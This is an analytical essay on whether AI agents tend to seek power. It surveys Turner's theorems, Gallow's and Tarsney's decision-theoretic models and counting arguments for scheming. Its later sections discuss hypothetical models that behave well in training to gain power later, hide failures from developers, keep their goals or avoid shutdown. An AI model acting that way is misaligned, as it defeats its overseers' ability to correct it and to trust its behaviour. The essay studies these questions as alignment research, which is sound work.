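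The lamp example shows both results. Adding a log of button presses splits the all-dark sequence into three. If we draw a new utility for each of the nine resulting sequences, the chance that breaking the lamp is best rises from 1/7 to 1/3. If we keep the original seven utilities and give the three all-dark sequences the same one, the chance stays at 1/7. This is an extreme version of the correlated-rewards repair, in which the rewards of states that differ only in the log have a correlation of 1.

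Turner's reply explains why the two models disagree, but it also supports part of Ofer's complaint. Turner accepts that, in the new model, ignoring the log is a heavy structural assumption about rewards. The original model contained the same assumption, but it was harder to notice because that model had no log.

### Coherence and the twitching robot

Rohin Shah, a co-author of the 2021 theorems, used goals about histories to criticise a different argument for expecting dangerous goals. That argument starts from the von Neumann-Morgenstern (VNM) theorem, under which an agent whose preferences between gambles satisfy a few consistency conditions acts as if it were maximising expected utility. Some people inferred that a highly capable AI would be coherent in this sense and would therefore pursue goals in the single-minded way that makes power useful.

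Shah replied that any behaviour whatsoever maximises some utility function over histories. Take any policy π, and let h be the history so far and a the agent's next action. Then define

U(h, a) = 1 if π would choose a after h, and 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows π gets a reward of 1 at every step, the maximum. A robot that twitches forever therefore maximises a utility function that rewards exactly those twitches. It doesn't need money or allies, and if it breaks down, we can say its goal was to twitch until then and stop.

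Shah's argument is about what coherence rules out, so it doesn't require a measure. It doesn't imply that twitching robots are likely, and Shah agreed that nobody would want to build one. He thought there could be good reasons to expect AI systems to pursue goals, but that those reasons would have to come from facts about the people or processes that create the systems.

In another post, *When Most VNM-Coherent Preference Orderings Have Convergent Instrumental Incentives*, Turner asks what coherence implies for *most* preferences. Each coherent set of preferences over gambles corresponds to a utility function that is unique except for the choice of zero and unit. Permuting the outcomes changes both in the same way. So if two-thirds of the permutations of a utility function make it best to keep options open, so do two-thirds of the permutations of the matching preferences.

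Turner concludes that coherence can be evidence that an agent will try to stay alive or keep its options open, if its preferences are about the right kind of outcome. Coherent preferences over histories that include actions provide no such evidence. This fits with Shah's point, because the evidence depends on an assumption about what the agent's preferences are about, and coherence can't justify that assumption.

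In AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace accepts that Shah is right about what is logically possible. She thinks coherence arguments still matter because they identify pressures on real systems. An agent with incoherent preferences has a reason to reform them, designers who want agents to succeed have a reason to make them more coherent, and selection for success favors more coherent agents.

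These pressures seem real, but making a system more consistent doesn't by itself give it goals about outcomes. The twitching robot is already perfectly consistent without them. Training supplies such goals when it rewards results. For example, a company that trains an agent to fix software will usually reward it for a working program, regardless of which keys it pressed. This makes goals about outcomes more plausible than goals about exact sequences of actions, though it doesn't make every goal about outcomes equally likely.

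### Rewards based on features

Most permutations of a realistic reward function would destroy its pattern, as in the clean house example. In later work on more realistic objectives, Turner therefore studied rewards that depend on a few features of each state, such as the dots Pac-Man has eaten.

The designer chooses a weight for each feature, and we permute these weights instead of the rewards of individual states. In one example, an agent can go left, where it can stop at a triangle or a blank space, or right, where it can stop at a circle, a star or another blank space.

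If all five stopping places have independent rewards, going right is best with probability 3/5. If only the shapes matter, so that a blank space is worth zero and each shape has an independent positive weight, going right is best with probability 2/3, because it leads to two of the three shapes. Ignoring some differences between states has slightly raised this probability.

But if all the weights are negative, the agent wants to avoid every shape. It can do so equally well in either direction, no matter how the weights are arranged.

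The sign of the weights also determines whether an agent wants resources. Suppose a game rewards an agent for the iron and coal it has at the end, with weights of 3 and 1. Swapping the weights changes which resource it prefers, but it still wants both. With weights of −3 and −1, it wants to get rid of both, and swapping the weights doesn't change that. We therefore can't use permutations to determine whether agents will want to accumulate resources in this game. That depends on whether developers are more likely to choose positive or negative weights. Positive weights seem much more likely, since people usually give AI systems tasks that involve producing or obtaining something.

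### Is there a right way to divide up the world?

Under certain assumptions, instrumental convergence disappears if we count two states as different whenever they differ physically at all, even though this division may seem neutral. If the laws of nature are deterministic and reversible, the complete state of the world at one time determines its past. As Ofer pointed out, the state then contains an implicit log of the agent's actions, at least if different actions always have different physical effects. Giving each complete physical state an independent reward is therefore like giving one to each sequence of button presses.

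This is weak evidence that real agents won't seek power. An agent with such rewards would care about the position of every atom, with no pattern to its preferences, and no training process is likely to produce one. But it does show that using the most objective division of states doesn't support the claim that most goals favour survival.

Turner proposed using the agent's own inputs and outputs instead. A system that plays Pac-Man receives the game screen and sends back a move. Once developers have decided how to encode screens and moves, the game's rules determine the rest of the model. The claim that dying to the red ghost is "secretly" 5 googolplex different states is therefore a factual claim about the encoding, and it is false. Turner agrees that if it were true, optimal policies would tend to die at once.

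A commenter replied that this moves the subjective choice to the encoding. One could describe Pac-Man with three states: the starting position, death by the red ghost, and survival. Survival would then have no numerical advantage. The commenter thought developers would reject an encoding this crude because they need good performance, and would reject one that logs every action because they need simplicity. Turner answered that the encoding doesn't have to be unique, and that to predict what an agent will do, we should consider the encodings developers might actually use and the rewards they might choose with each.

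The encoding determines which states can have different rewards, so Turner is right that an observer can't split states at will. But the rewards for those states may not be independent. In the version of Pac-Man that Turner and colleagues analyse, the "game over" screen shows the final position. An agent that avoids the first ghost may be able to die later in many other positions, and each counts as a separate ending. If the agent doesn't care where it dies, counting these endings separately exaggerates the advantage of surviving the first ghost.

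It seems better to divide states by the features that a system's learned goal can depend on. A difference the system can't represent can't affect its preferences, and one it represents but ignores needn't count either. Turner later suggested something similar, writing that the theorems are interesting when applied to a system's internal utility function over the concepts it uses to plan.

To decide how to count outcomes, we would already have to know a good deal about the system. For example, developers could pause an AI system, delete it or replace it with a newer version. If the system treats these as one outcome among ten with independent values, shutdown is best with probability 10%. If it treats them as three outcomes, alongside nine others, the probability is 25%. Researchers might learn which description fits by studying how the system represents shutdown. They would still need to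 know whether training made some of these outcomes more attractive than others, because having separate concepts for two outcomes doesn't make the system equally likely to prefer either one.

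## Random desires in decision theory

The philosophers Gallow and Tarsney both use decision theory to ask what an ideally rational agent would probably do if its goals were random. Gallow finds no general tendency towards survival, resources or most of the other means on Bostrom's list, while Tarsney finds that several kinds of power are convergent instrumental goals. Much of this disagreement, too, comes from different choices about what counts as a separate outcome.

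### Desires over whole worlds

Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose unknown desires give a number D(W) to each world W on a finite list. He calls these desires "sampled randomly" if our probabilities for the numbers meet three main conditions:

- Every world has the same expected value, μ.
- Each world's value is as likely to be some distance above μ as the same distance below it.
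- Learning how much Sia wants some worlds tells us nothing about how much she wants the others.

An act counts as convergent if Sia chooses it from a menu of n acts with probability above 1/n. This is a low bar, since an act with a 2% chance of being chosen from a menu of 100 would pass.

The chance that Sia's random desires favour an act depends on whether the worlds include a record of her choice. Suppose she can order red, green or blue paint, or take an unlabelled tin that is equally likely to contain any of the three. If she cares only about the colour she ends up with, there are three worlds, one for each colour, and the tin can never be strictly better than every other option. Gallow calls this a small-world decision because different acts can lead to the same world.

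In a grand-world decision, every world includes the act that led to it. Red paint that Sia ordered and red paint that came as a surprise are then different worlds, so there are six worlds, and some possible desires make the tin the best choice. Gallow's Proposition 2 proves that, for any act in such a decision, infinitely many desires make that act the best choice. If Sia's values for the six worlds are drawn independently from the same bell curve, the tin is best with probability 18.5% and each of the labelled colours with probability 27.2%.

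Gallow thinks grand worlds are the right setting for predictions about real agents. He doesn't want to rule out in advance that Sia, if she wants to calculate digits of pi, would prefer not to interrupt the calculation to repurpose humanity's atoms.

### One-off choices

Proposition 3 covers any two acts with different expected consequences. If Sia's desires are sampled randomly, they are as likely to favour the first act as the second. To see why, let P_A(W) be the probability of world W if she chooses act A. The difference in expected utility between A and B is

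Σ [P_A(W) − P_B(W)] · (D(W) − μ).

If we reflect each of her desires around μ, a world valued at 3 above μ becomes a world valued at 3 below it. The difference in value between the two acts stays the same size but changes sign. The reflected desires are as probable as the original ones, so each act is better half the time.

No act in a one-off decision can have more than a 50% chance of being best, because it has to beat every alternative and has only an even chance against each. Proposition 5 shows that in a grand-world decision with n acts, each has at least a 1/2^(n−1) chance of being chosen, which is 25% for three acts and 12.5% for four. An act has to beat n − 1 alternatives, and beating one is evidence that Sia values the act highly, which makes the act more likely to beat the next.

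Between these limits, acts with more predictable consequences do better. Proposition 4 assumes that the worlds' values are independent draws from the same bell curve, with standard deviation σ. The expected utility of A then has a standard deviation of σ‖P_A‖, where

‖P_A‖ = √(Σ P_A(W)²).

The length of an act's probability vector is 1 if its outcome is certain and 1/2 if its probability is spread evenly over four worlds. Averaging over several worlds tends to cancel out very high and very low values, and an act needs a high value to come first among many. If Sia chooses between one act with a certain outcome and two that are each spread evenly over four worlds, the act with the certain outcome is best with probability 40%, and each of the others with probability 30%. The act with the certain outcome is also the most likely to be worst.

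When Gallow posted a draft of *Instrumental Convergence?* on a forum in 2023, some commenters objected to the independence condition because they expected an agent to value similar worlds similarly. The reflection argument for Proposition 3 also works for correlated desires, as long as reflecting all of them at once leaves their joint probability unchanged. But the objection matters for the other two results.

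If the values of the four worlds have a correlation of 0.9, the standard deviation for an act spread over them is 0.96σ instead of 0.5σ, so its unpredictability hardly counts against it. The lower limit can also fail. If Sia's desire for a colour she ordered has a correlation of 0.9 with her desire for the same colour from the unlabelled tin, the tin's chance of being best falls from 18.5% to 3.6%, below the 12.5% that Proposition 5 guarantees for independent desires. At a correlation of 1 it falls to zero, as in the small-world decision.

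### Choices made in stages

Many of the means on Bostrom's list are useful because they help an agent later, so considering only one-off decisions misses much of their usefulness. For decisions with several stages, Gallow considers two kinds of agent. A resolute agent picks the best complete plan at the start and sticks to it. A sophisticated agent predicts what she will want to do at later stages and chooses her first step accordingly.

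Suppose Sia is offered a different prize on each of five days, and the game ends when she takes one. If she turns down the first four, she gets the fifth. A resolute Sia has five plans, one for each prize, and four of them begin with waiting. If each prize is equally likely to be her favourite, she waits on the first day with probability 80%. A sophisticated Sia waits with the same probability, because she compares the first prize with the best of the other four. Gallow concludes that, other things being equal, an agent with random desires is more likely to make choices that lead to more choices.

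He warns that this is different from a tendency to stay alive. Imagine that Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one in six chance of dying. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. With at most ten rounds there are eleven plans, and ten of them begin with pulling the trigger, so a resolute Sia who is equally likely to choose any plan would probably play. This result depends on her valuing survival after three rounds quite differently from survival after four. If she cared only about whether she was alive at the end, half of all random desires would favour the safe option.

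Gallow does find some support for Bostrom's claim that agents will try to preserve their desires. Suppose Sia will choose between two prizes, a and b, but can first change her desires so that she will choose a. Changing them leads to one world, in which she has new desires and gets a. Keeping them lets her pick the better of two worlds. If the three worlds' values are independent draws from the same distribution, keeping her desires is best with probability 2/3.

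As in the game with five prizes, the reason is that she can reach more worlds if she keeps her desires. This reason would not apply if the new desires led to more options than the old ones. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) go further in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals at all.

Gallow therefore finds biases towards acts that leave less to chance, towards choices that allow more choices later and, in many decisions, towards keeping one's desires. He finds no general bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, new technology or resources. If Sia enhanced her own intelligence, she might even leave more to chance, because she can't foresee what a smarter version of herself would choose.

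A commenter suggested that eliminating other agents would make the world more predictable, so the first bias should favour it. Gallow replied that the attempt would depend on how people responded, which may be hard to predict. A world with other people in it might also give Sia more decisions to make. Even if a bias made extermination more likely than gardening, both could still be unlikely. For example, people asked to name a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but both answers are unlikely.

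Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, reaches a similarly sceptical conclusion by asking what it means for an action to "promote" a goal. He argues that neither an account based on probability nor one based on fit supports the claim that almost any goal would give a superintelligent agent a reason to acquire extreme amounts of resources.

### Plans that share a first step

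Another commenter on the draft argued that the relevant question is how many of the *best* plans begin by improving technology, which Proposition 3 does not address. Almost all of them could begin that way without contradicting the proposition, even if two complete plans are equally likely to beat each other.

A small example shows that the commenter is right about this. Suppose Sia can make a simple part now, or upgrade her workshop and then make any one of nine advanced parts. Each of these ten plans has a guaranteed result, and the value Sia places on each result is an independent draw from the same bell curve. Any plan has a 50% chance of beating any other and a 10% chance of being best overall. But nine of the ten begin with the upgrade, so Sia upgrades with probability 90%.

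Gallow's analysis of staged choices already allows for this, since the upgrade leads to more choices. In his reply, Gallow pointed out that plans of this kind also tend to leave more to chance, and said he had no idea which of the two biases would win in the commenter's case. In the workshop we can calculate it:

| Results of each advanced part | Simple parts available | Chance that upgrading is best |
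|---|---|---|
| Certain | 1 | 90% |
| Spread evenly over 4 worlds | 1 | 76% |
| Spread evenly over 100 worlds | 1 | 56% |
| Spread evenly over 100 worlds | 2 | 31% |

With only one simple part, at least 50% of random desires favour upgrading, because each advanced part has an even chance of beating the simple one. With two simple parts and very unpredictable advanced ones, most random desires favour making a simple part now. So which choice most random desires favour depends on both the number of plans and how predictable their results are.

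The commenter also made a stronger claim. Suppose upgrading gives Sia no more options but makes each one more effective, so that she can change the world by 0.1 units at a time instead of 0.01. The commenter thought most random agents would still upgrade, even though neither of Gallow's biases applies.

On Gallow's measure this is false. If Sia has three later options whether or not she upgrades, each with a certain result, there are six possible worlds with independent values, and upgrading is best with probability 50%. The claim becomes true if she values similar worlds similarly. In the extreme case, the three small changes she can make without the upgrade are so alike that they share one value, while the three large changes she can make with it have independent values. Three of the four values then belong to worlds she can reach only by upgrading, so upgrading is best with probability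 75%.

The commenter's assumption seems more realistic. Technology is useful largely because it can make large changes, so a measure that gives tiny changes equal weight will leave out much of technology's value.

### Tarsney's random utility functions

Tarsney considers an agent that moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events until it reaches one of at least three final outcomes. The agent's utility function gives each outcome a number between 0 and 1. At any point in the tree, the agent can bring about a set of lotteries, which are probability distributions over the outcomes. Tarsney takes an agent to have more power when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries.

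He calls a utility function randomly generated if it comes from a permutation-symmetric measure that is also regular and almost surely non-uniform. A regular measure gives positive probability to every set of utility functions with positive volume, and an almost surely non-uniform measure gives zero probability to the agent finding all outcomes equally good. He doesn't assume that the utilities of different outcomes are independent.

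Tarsney then considers a choice between two positions, one of which is more powerful in some specified sense. That kind of power is weakly convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the other, strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose it, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1. Each condition must hold for every measure with the three properties. If two positions have equal expected utility, the agent picks one at random.

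He examines four ways in which one position can be more powerful than another.

| What the more powerful position offers | Strongest kind of convergence |
|---|---|
| Every lottery the other position offers, and more (inclusion) | Strict |
| Every lottery the other offers, with room to move away from each in every direction (interiority) | Absolute |
| A copy of the other's lotteries with the outcomes relabelled, and more (permuted inclusion) | Weak |
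| A relabelled copy, with room to move in every direction (permuted interiority) | Strict |

An agent can't be worse off in a position that offers every option a weaker position does, because it can still choose what it would have chosen in the weaker one. Suppose one position guarantees outcome A and another lets the agent choose between A and B. If the agent prefers B, it takes the position with the choice, and if it prefers A, it is indifferent between the positions and picks one at random. If it is equally likely to prefer A or B, with no ties, it chooses the more powerful position with probability 75%.

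With interiority, the agent gains from a stronger position unless it values all outcomes equally. Suppose a weak position gives each of three outcomes a one in three chance, while a stronger one lets the agent raise any one of them to 40% and lower the other two to 30% each. The agent can then make its favourite outcome more likely. If that outcome is worth 1 and the others are worth 0, the stronger position raises its expected utility from 1/3 to 0.4. To reach that position, it would accept up to a one in six risk of getting a utility of 0 instead.

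Permuted inclusion is weaker because the extra lotteries may help only agents that would have chosen that position anyway. In Tarsney's example, going up gives a 1/2 chance of outcome 1, a 1/3 chance of outcome 2 and a 1/6 chance of outcome 3. Going down lets the agent choose between two lotteries:

- 1/3 for outcome 1, 1/2 for outcome 2 and 1/6 for outcome 3
- 1/6 for outcome 1, 2/3 for outcome 2 and 1/6 for outcome 3

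If we swap the labels of outcomes 1 and 2, the lottery from going up becomes the first lottery available from going down. Going down also offers an additional lottery, so it is more powerful. But agents go up if they prefer outcome 1 and down if they prefer outcome 2. Since the two preferences are equally likely, so are the two choices. The additional lottery doesn't change this because it is useful only to agents that prefer outcome 2, who go down anyway.

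Permuted interiority avoids this problem. If the more powerful position has room to move in every direction, agents that were almost indifferent between the two positions gain something extra from it, and so prefer it. Some agents still won't prefer it, because the ability to make small adjustments to a lottery that mostly produces B is little use to an agent that wants A.

Tarsney applies these results to some of the means on Bostrom's list. A destroyed agent can no longer affect anything, so only one lottery is available to it. If it survived, it could presumably get the same lottery by doing nothing, and it would usually have other options. Survival is therefore an example of inclusion and typically of interiority. Free information also never removes a lottery, since the agent can ignore what it learns. Gaining money, energy or computing power may come close to interiority if it makes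 the agent better at pursuing any goal. Tarsney admits that these examples are somewhat idealised, and that real choices usually close off some possibilities while opening others.

### Why symmetry can't rank every pair of options

One might hope for a complete ranking, such as a numerical power score, under which a random agent would always be more likely to choose the higher-ranked position. Tarsney proves in his Proposition 5 that no such ranking exists. With three outcomes, his proof compares these two positions:

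- Removing. The agent rules out one outcome and faces an even chance of the other two.
- Boosting. The agent picks one outcome to have probability 3/5, and the others have probability 1/5 each.

Suppose a measure always assigns 0 to one outcome and 1 to the other two, with each outcome equally likely to be the bad one. An agent drawn from this measure guarantees itself a utility of 1 by removing the bad outcome. Boosting a good outcome gives an expected utility of only 3/5 + 1/5 = 4/5, so every such agent prefers removing the bad one.

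Now suppose one outcome is worth 1 and the other two are worth 0. Removing a bad outcome gives an expected value of 1/2, while boosting the good one gives 3/5, so every agent of this kind prefers boosting.

Both measures are symmetric. They aren't regular, because they allow only utilities of exactly 0 and 1, but we can fix this by spreading a tiny amount of probability over all other utility functions, which barely changes the results. So whether we ranked removing or boosting higher, we would be wrong under one acceptable measure. Calling them equal would be wrong under both, since a random agent would be more likely to choose boosting under one and removing under the other.

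More generally, we can rescale any utility function so that the worst outcome is worth 0, the best 1 and the middle one m. Removing the worst outcome gives (1 + m)/2 and boosting the best gives (3 + m)/5, so removing the worst is better whenever m is above 1/3. If the three utilities are drawn independently from a uniform distribution, this happens with probability 2/3. If they are drawn from a normal distribution instead, the probability is about 68%. These measures agree closely, but symmetry doesn't justify using either.

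Tarsney explains the result by distinguishing agents that are easy to please from those that are hard to please. The first kind finds most outcomes nearly perfect and mainly wants to avoid the few bad ones, while the second finds most outcomes nearly worthless and mainly wants to make its few favourites more likely. Both want power, but different kinds of it, and we can't tell which kind to expect if we don't know the agents' goals.

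### Near-absolute power

An agent with absolute power could bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever its utility function, it could get its favourite outcome, so no other position could be worth more to it. This holds whether the agent is easy or hard to please. Tarsney accepts that absolute power is probably unattainable, but small changes in the available lotteries change a position's value only slightly, so near-absolute power is almost as attractive.

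For example, suppose an agent could bring about whichever of the three outcomes it chose with probability 95%, and otherwise got the worst one. This near-absolute power would be worth 0.95 to every agent. Boosting is never worth more than 0.8, and removing is worth more than 0.95 only if m is above 0.9, which has a 10% chance under independent uniform utilities. Near-absolute power is therefore worth more than both alternatives with probability 90%, although a measure that put m above 0.9 for most agents could reverse this.

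The measure matters more when seeking power is risky. Suppose a failed attempt leads to the worst outcome, and the agent could remove an outcome instead. The attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success is above about 53% when m is 0, or about 95% when m is 0.8. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is more informative about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power than about agents in a world where even the most powerful have to deal with many others.

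An agent can have absolute power in this sense without disempowering anyone else. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza. They all happen to want the same toppings, but they are so deferential that any of them could get any other combination by asking, so each has absolute power over the order. Conflict becomes likely when agents want different things and won't defer to each other.

Thorstad's doubts about the step from seeking power to disempowering humanity apply here too. He thinks most people don't seek world domination partly because they find it unappealing, not just because they expect to fail.

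In Tarsney's main model, an agent can dislike ruling the world only if the final outcomes specify whether it did. But absolute power as he defines it is then impossible, because no amount of power can bring about a world in which the agent never had any. The argument that near-absolute power appeals to almost every agent therefore depends on agents caring much more about what they get than about how they get it.

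### The source of the disagreement

The same assumption, about whether different acts can lead to the same outcome, accounts for most of the difference between Gallow's verdict and Tarsney's. Their measures also differ in other ways. Gallow requires independence, which rules out Tarsney's measure with exactly one bad outcome. Tarsney requires that outcomes be interchangeable, whereas Gallow lets the values of some worlds vary more than those of others. But independent draws from a single bell curve satisfy Gallow's requirements, and they also satisfy Tarsney's if the resulting utilities are squeezed into the range from 0 to 1. We can use such draws to test the effect of changing this assumption alone.

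The earlier choice was between an even chance of three outcomes and a position in which the agent can raise the probability of any one of them to 40%. On Tarsney's approach, both positions lead to the same three outcomes, and the agent chooses the more powerful position with probability 100%. In a grand-world decision, each position leads to three different worlds, making six in total. If the values of these worlds are independent draws from a bell curve, the agent chooses the more powerful position with probability 54%. The other 46% of the time, it wants the worlds that follow from the weaker position enough to give up the extra control.

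The two approaches differ in how strongly the agent's value for an outcome in one position is correlated with its value for the same outcome in the other. Gallow's independence condition corresponds to a correlation of 0, and Tarsney's shared outcomes to a correlation of 1. Between these, the agent has a 63% chance of choosing the more powerful position at a correlation of 0.9 and an 81% chance at 0.99.

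Gallow's measure can also favour survival when staying alive leaves more worlds within reach. He accepts that the bias towards more choices will sometimes have this effect, but denies that it does so reliably enough to support a general prediction.

In his conclusion, Tarsney considers agents with preferences about their own actions. He grants that such preferences would rule out absolute convergence, because an agent might have an arbitrarily strong aversion to seeking power. But he suggests that, if we don't know the agent's preferences, an attraction to power-seeking is just as likely, so power could still be convergent in the weak or strict sense. The 54% in the example fits this suggestion, since it is above one half, as strict convergence requires. But it would be a poor basis for predicting what any particular agent will do.

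Neither a correlation of 0 nor one of 1 describes people very well. Most of us would value earned and stolen money similarly in many ways, but the difference can be enough to stop us from stealing. An AI system that developers also train to follow rules might care more about such differences than one they reward only for results. The strength of these preferences depends on training, and neither philosopher's conditions on random desires include information about training.

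## Counting arguments for scheming

The counting argument for scheming uses some information about training, because it compares only models that perform well in it. Its proponents accept that training can find the tiny fraction of neural networks that behave as developers want, but they think schemers outnumber all other models within that fraction.

### Four ways to collect gold coins

Carlsmith imagines a model that developers reward for collecting gold coins during an episode, which is roughly the stretch of time over which training pushes the model to do well. He assumes that the model pursues goals and knows it is in training. Four kinds of model could then collect a lot of coins:

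- A training saint wants gold coins during the episode, which is exactly what developers reward.
- A misgeneralised model wants something else that nearly always leads to coins, such as touching shiny objects.
- A reward-seeker wants the reward itself.
- A schemer wants something beyond the episode, and collects coins because doing well in training will help it gain power later.

The argument has four steps:

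1. A model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to do well: coins, a very close stand-in for coins, or reward.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal. It might want as many paperclips as possible over all time, or as many staples, or as much happiness.
3. So there are more schemers that do well in training than non-schemers that do.
4. Other things equal, we should therefore expect training to produce a schemer.

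Step 2 depends on scheming being a good strategy. A model that collects coins to stop training from changing its goal gains nothing if training changes the goal anyway. Carlsmith thinks this could well happen, since training keeps adjusting the model's parameters. A model might have other reasons to scheme, such as wanting AIs in general to gain power, whatever those AIs value. But some of these reasons apply only to models with quite specific goals, so relying on them makes step 2 less convincing.

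### The strict version and the hazy version

The argument needs a measure to get from step 3 to step 4. In what Carlsmith calls the strict counting argument, the conclusion follows directly from the count, so each individual model that does well must get about the same probability. He uses an analogy to explain why we might divide probability among kinds of model instead. Suppose Bob eats out in a town with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If he is equally likely to pick each restaurant, there is a 91% chance that he eats Chinese food. But if we don't know which cuisine he prefers, a figure closer to 50% seems reasonable.

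Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version of the counting argument. In this version, there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still do well in training, so we should take the possibility seriously unless we have a strong reason to think that training avoids schemers. The number of goals still matters. A model might also behave well because it wants the staff who built it to get raises, but Carlsmith would give this possibility little weight because it requires one unusual goal.

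We can think of the hazy version as a compromise between two measures. Give weight λ to a measure that treats all individual models as equally likely, and 1 − λ to one that treats the four kinds as equally likely. If nearly all the models that do well are schemers, the probability of a schemer is about

λ + (1 − λ)/4,

which is 25% when λ is 0 and about 63% when λ is 1/2. Carlsmith doesn't offer a formula like this. He calls the hazy version unprincipled and informal, and worries that it may persuade him partly because people around him take scheming so seriously. His overall estimate, for a somewhat better than human-level model that pursues goals and knows it is in training, is also about 25%, but it takes account of reasons to expect training to disfavour schemers.

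If there were 2^100 schemer-like goals for every other goal, 100 bits of selection against schemers would offset that ratio, and a large training run may have more than a million steps. But rewarding models for collecting coins doesn't provide this selection if schemers collect as many coins as other models. Carlsmith's main hope is that scheming requires extra reasoning, which would slightly reduce the model's performance.

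### The same argument about overfitting

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (AI Optimists, 2024), the machine learning researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope apply this style of reasoning to a question with a known answer, whether trained networks overfit. A network overfits if it does well on its training examples but badly on new ones. More networks overfit than generalise, because a network that generalises has to give the right answers to new examples, whereas one that overfits can give almost any answers. By the same logic, we should expect training to produce a network that overfits. Before deep learning, many researchers did expect models with more parameters than data points to overfit.

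Their example is a network that learns to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 10,000 possibilities for each number, which makes 10^8 pairs, and 19,999 possible sums, from 0 to 19,998. The number of ways to assign one of these sums to every pair is

19,999^(10^8) ≈ 10^430,100,828.

The training set contains 992 problems. About 10^430,096,561 of the assignments get all 992 right, because the answers to the other 99,999,008 problems can be anything.

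If we picked one of these assignments at random, each of the remaining answers would have a one in 19,999 chance of being right, so we would expect about 5,000 correct answers out of nearly 100 million. Belrose and Pope found the chance of getting more than half right too small for standard software to compute, but it is easy to estimate by hand. Call the number of remaining problems N. There are at most 2^N ways to choose which answers are right, and each requires about N/2 lucky guesses, so the chance is at most

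2^N × (1/19,999)^(N/2) ≈ 1 in 10^185,000,000.

Yet real networks trained on these 992 problems do generalise to new ones.

Networks can overfit, so an inability to overfit doesn't explain why they generalise. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that were nearly perfect on their training data but got less than 53% of new examples right, where guessing would give 50%. Ordinary training produced a network that got 98.5% right, even though there were many bad networks close to it in parameter space. If we judged by counting functions, we would also expect larger networks to generalise worse, because they can represent more functions, but Belrose and Pope report that wider networks usually generalise better.

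This is overwhelming evidence that training doesn't pick evenly among the functions that fit the data. It is weaker evidence for the AI Optimists essay's claim that deep learning is strongly biased towards networks that generalise the way people want. As one commenter pointed out, people also learn to predict how networks will generalise. When a network generalises badly, its developers collect more varied data and try again. They can do this only for failures they notice, and a schemer would try to hide its failures.

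### Are there goals to count?

Belrose and Pope think both arguments fail because they rely on the principle of indifference, which gives conflicting answers when people divide up the possibilities differently. They argue that the principle seems to work for dice only because people make dice to be fair, and that even then it works only when applied to the faces. If all of a die's orientations in space were equally likely, it would nearly always come to rest at a tilt.

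They also consider a way to rescue the argument for scheming. The philosopher Michael Huemer suggests applying indifference only to the more fundamental of two variables, the one that explains the other. If a model's goal explains its behaviour, we could spread probability evenly over goals without spreading it evenly over behaviours. The argument for scheming might then survive while the one for overfitting failed.

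Belrose and Pope reject this because they doubt that a model has a separate "slot" that training could fill with one goal or another, which the rest of the model would then work to achieve. On their view, which they call goal reductionism, a model learns many habits that different situations trigger, and a goal is just a convenient description of the resulting behaviour. They point out that a general-purpose planner with an interchangeable goal would be inefficient, because it would have to retain information useful only for goals it doesn't have.

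They add that even a system with an explicit internal objective may not pursue it as a schemer would. In their example, a hospital's planning system asks a language model for many operation plans and chooses the one that a classifier rates as least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. If the system considered an enormous number of plans, it would probably choose one that exploited a flaw in the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room constantly and never operating. It probably wouldn't choose to blackmail the hospital into cancelling all surgery, because the features the classifier learned from past cases wouldn't give that plan the best score.

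The hospital example shows that finding an objective inside a system isn't enough to predict scheming. But it involves a simple search through one-off plans, and a system that developers train to complete long projects might use its objective quite differently. In his reply, Carlsmith gave the example of booking a flight because he wants to go to New York. He represents that goal and how the flight would achieve it, and both representations help explain what he does. He agreed that scheming would be a much stranger hypothesis if models had goals only in a very loose sense, but he thought this was less of a worry for models that plan as strategically as people do.

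Goal reductionism also doesn't remove the need to choose a measure. We can still ask, without mentioning goals, how many of the networks that behave well in training would seize power if they had a real opportunity. To answer that, we need a measure over networks.

### Hubinger: count programs, not functions

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic and one of the main proponents of the counting argument, agreed that counting functions is unsound but replied that he had never meant to count them. He said his arguments were about parameter settings or the strings of bits that make up computer programs.

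Hubinger illustrated the difference between counting functions and counting programs with data points that lie on a line. Someone who counts functions would expect a learner to memorise the points, because there is only one way to continue the line but endless ways to fit the points and do something else everywhere else. Hubinger thought the mistake was to say that there is only one way to continue the line. Many programs do it, because we can take the shortest one and add any comments or unused code.

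Another commenter made the same point with a network that works like a one-megabyte file, which has 8 million bits. If memorising the training data takes half the file, the other 4 million bits can be anything, so there are 2^4,000,000 such files. If a general rule takes only a kilobyte, or 8,000 bits, then 7,992,000 bits are free, and the files that use the rule outnumber those that memorise by 2^3,992,000 to one. Counting programs this way predicts that networks will generalise.

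The same method can favour schemers. In a later discussion of the AI Optimists essay, the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes argued that counting and simplicity are "two sides of the same coin". If a program behaves well whatever its long-term goal, random bits can fill in the goal, whereas a program that works only with one particular goal needs bits to specify it.

Suppose that specifying a suitable non-schemer's goal takes g bits, and that scheming takes s extra bits of machinery, for example to work out when to behave. If every bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, then

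P(schemer) ÷ P(non-schemer) = 2^(g − s).

With g = 20, schemers are 1,024 times as likely as non-schemers if s = 10, and 1/1,024 as likely if s = 30. Counting only the goals would favor schemers by about a million to one in both cases, because 20 bits can be filled in 2^20 ways. Byrnes would answer that much of the machinery shouldn't count toward s, since anyone asking about powerful AI already assumes that it can plan far ahead and deceive people effectively. That would make s smaller, but not zero if a model also needs extra structure to use those abilities against its developers.

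One of Belrose's two objections was that giving short programs more probability isn't indifference. Hubinger answered that this weighting follows from treating every bit as a fair coin toss, and he was right about the mathematics. Any particular sequence of k bits has probability 2^(−k), so a program that needs fewer bits is more likely to come up.

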